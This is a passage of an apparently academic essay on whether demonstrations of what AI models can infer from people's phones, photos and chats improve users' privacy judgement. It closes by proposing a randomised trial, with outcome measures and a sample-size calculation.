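Participants would correctly identify 20 percentage points more of the possible inferences, but only because they had become more likely to say yes. They would be no better at telling possible inferences from impossible ones. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 32%, d′, which measures that ability, would have risen to 0.94.

Showing people some failures might help to prevent this, and PRIVA-SEE did so by accident. If each of its five inferences had a 31% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 84% of participants would have seen at least one mistake. But a user can't tell whether a guess was wrong because the data didn't contain the answer or because the system was weak. Radway and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, since they used ten photos, a small cluster of processors and a three-minute limit. Someone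 who saw Llama 3.3 get their income wrong might reasonably conclude that their phone doesn't reveal it, even though a company with a newer model and their entire photo library might be able to infer it.

A demonstration that uses very little data can lead people to underestimate what AI can infer. GPT-4o tended to guess too low an age for Yu and colleagues' participants, and several said they were pleased. They may have learned that AI can't tell their age from a few minutes of likes and comments. That is a reasonable conclusion, but it is little evidence of what AI could infer from ten years of posts.

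Lessons about one device may not carry over to another. Some viewers of Kröger and colleagues' video felt safe because they didn't own a smart speaker, although phones and laptops record voices too. The researchers acknowledge that the video's slight emphasis on voice-controlled devices may have encouraged this reaction.

Some people believe the lesson and give up. One viewer of the video described "a great sense of helplessness", and another said "there is little we can do about it". Warshaw and colleagues mention earlier research in which some people reacted with learned helplessness to personality profiles based on their social media posts. A resigned person may predict inferences very well, so the lesson would look successful on a test of beliefs even though nothing else changed. Giving people something practical to do, as the photo app did with its editing tools, might reduce resignation,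 but none of these studies compared demonstrations with and without such tools.

People can also draw the wrong conclusion about what to do. After using the name tool, 72% of participants wanted the personal data that language models generate about them to be erased or corrected. Staufer and Morehouse found some signs that the model had learned about particular people. Its guesses were right 60.8% of the time for attributes that participants had seen or put online, and 32.2% of the time for the others. But where GPT-4o guessed someone's native language from their surname, there may be no record to erase. The pattern comes from other people with similar names, so deleting everything the model had learned about that person wouldn't change the guess. A demonstration that doesn't explain why a guess was right could leave people asking for a remedy that won't help them.

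### Showing guesses during a chat

A dashboard beside the chat could show users which remark revealed something about them, which a single report at the end of a session can't easily do. Chen and colleagues designed one in 2024 to let people see and change a model's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A user who mentioned his wife might see the estimate of his gender shift towards "male" and learn that the remark was a clue.

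This kind of immediate feedback seems to have helped Popowski and colleagues' participants learn, but users normally lack it. One of Ma and colleagues' participants got it from the photo app by judging which parts of a photo might be revealing, then uploading it to see whether she had missed anything. Users would probably learn more from a dashboard if it prompted them to guess before displaying an estimate, which would also guard against hindsight bias.

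A dashboard might also reassure people too much. One that covers four attributes gives no warning about an illness. As Radway and colleagues point out, such work reveals the guesses a model forms during an ordinary conversation, whereas PRIVA-SEE told its models to infer sensitive facts. A low reading for an attribute therefore doesn't mean that the model, or a stronger one, couldn't infer it from the same conversation if asked. A user who corrects a wrong estimate also gives the system the right answer, as in Kaneko and colleagues' simulations.

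### A trial that would settle it

Researchers could run a randomised trial to test whether any of this improves people's judgement. All participants would install an app like PRIVA-SEE and give it the same access. The first group would see inferences about themselves. The second would practise on other people's data by predicting whether a system could infer each attribute and then seeing the answer. The practice would include plenty of attributes the system can't infer. The third group would see only a list of the data the app had collected. This group would be a demanding control because its members would also discover what was on their phones and have the same chance to guess what the researchers wanted.

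The trial should measure all five outcomes separately:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of beliefs | Hits and false alarms on predictions about other people's data |
| Concern | Ratings of possible and impossible inferences |
| Intentions | Permissions that participants say they would grant |
| Behaviour | Permissions actually switched on a month later, checked with participants' consent |
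| Protection | Share of attributes that a current model can still infer from messages participants have rewritten |

Participants would make predictions before the lesson, straight after it and three months later, with different examples each time. The examples should use facts that real people have confirmed about themselves, and an attribute should count as inferable only if the system does clearly better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers should use the same model and settings, fixed in advance, for all three tests, so that changes in the system don't change which predictions are correct.

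All three groups need to take the first test, because taking it could itself teach people something. Kröger and colleagues detected no difference between people who had answered a question before the video and people who hadn't, but that was a single question about interest in a product. Making dozens of predictions would give people much more to think about.

The later tests should include kinds of data that the lesson didn't cover. If people practised on text and calendars, for instance, they should also judge photos and voice recordings. If they improved only on the kinds they had practised, that would suggest they had memorised useful clues, and each kind of data would then need its own lesson.

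A trial like this wouldn't have to be much larger than the existing studies. Suppose that the researchers want to detect a rise in the weighted score from 0.58, the average in Wang and colleagues' survey, to 0.63, and that individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 (a made-up figure). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 / 0.05)² ≈ 141

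To allow for 30% of participants dropping out before the last test, the researchers would have to recruit about 200 people per group, or 600 in total. They should compare the groups' false alarms as well as their overall scores.
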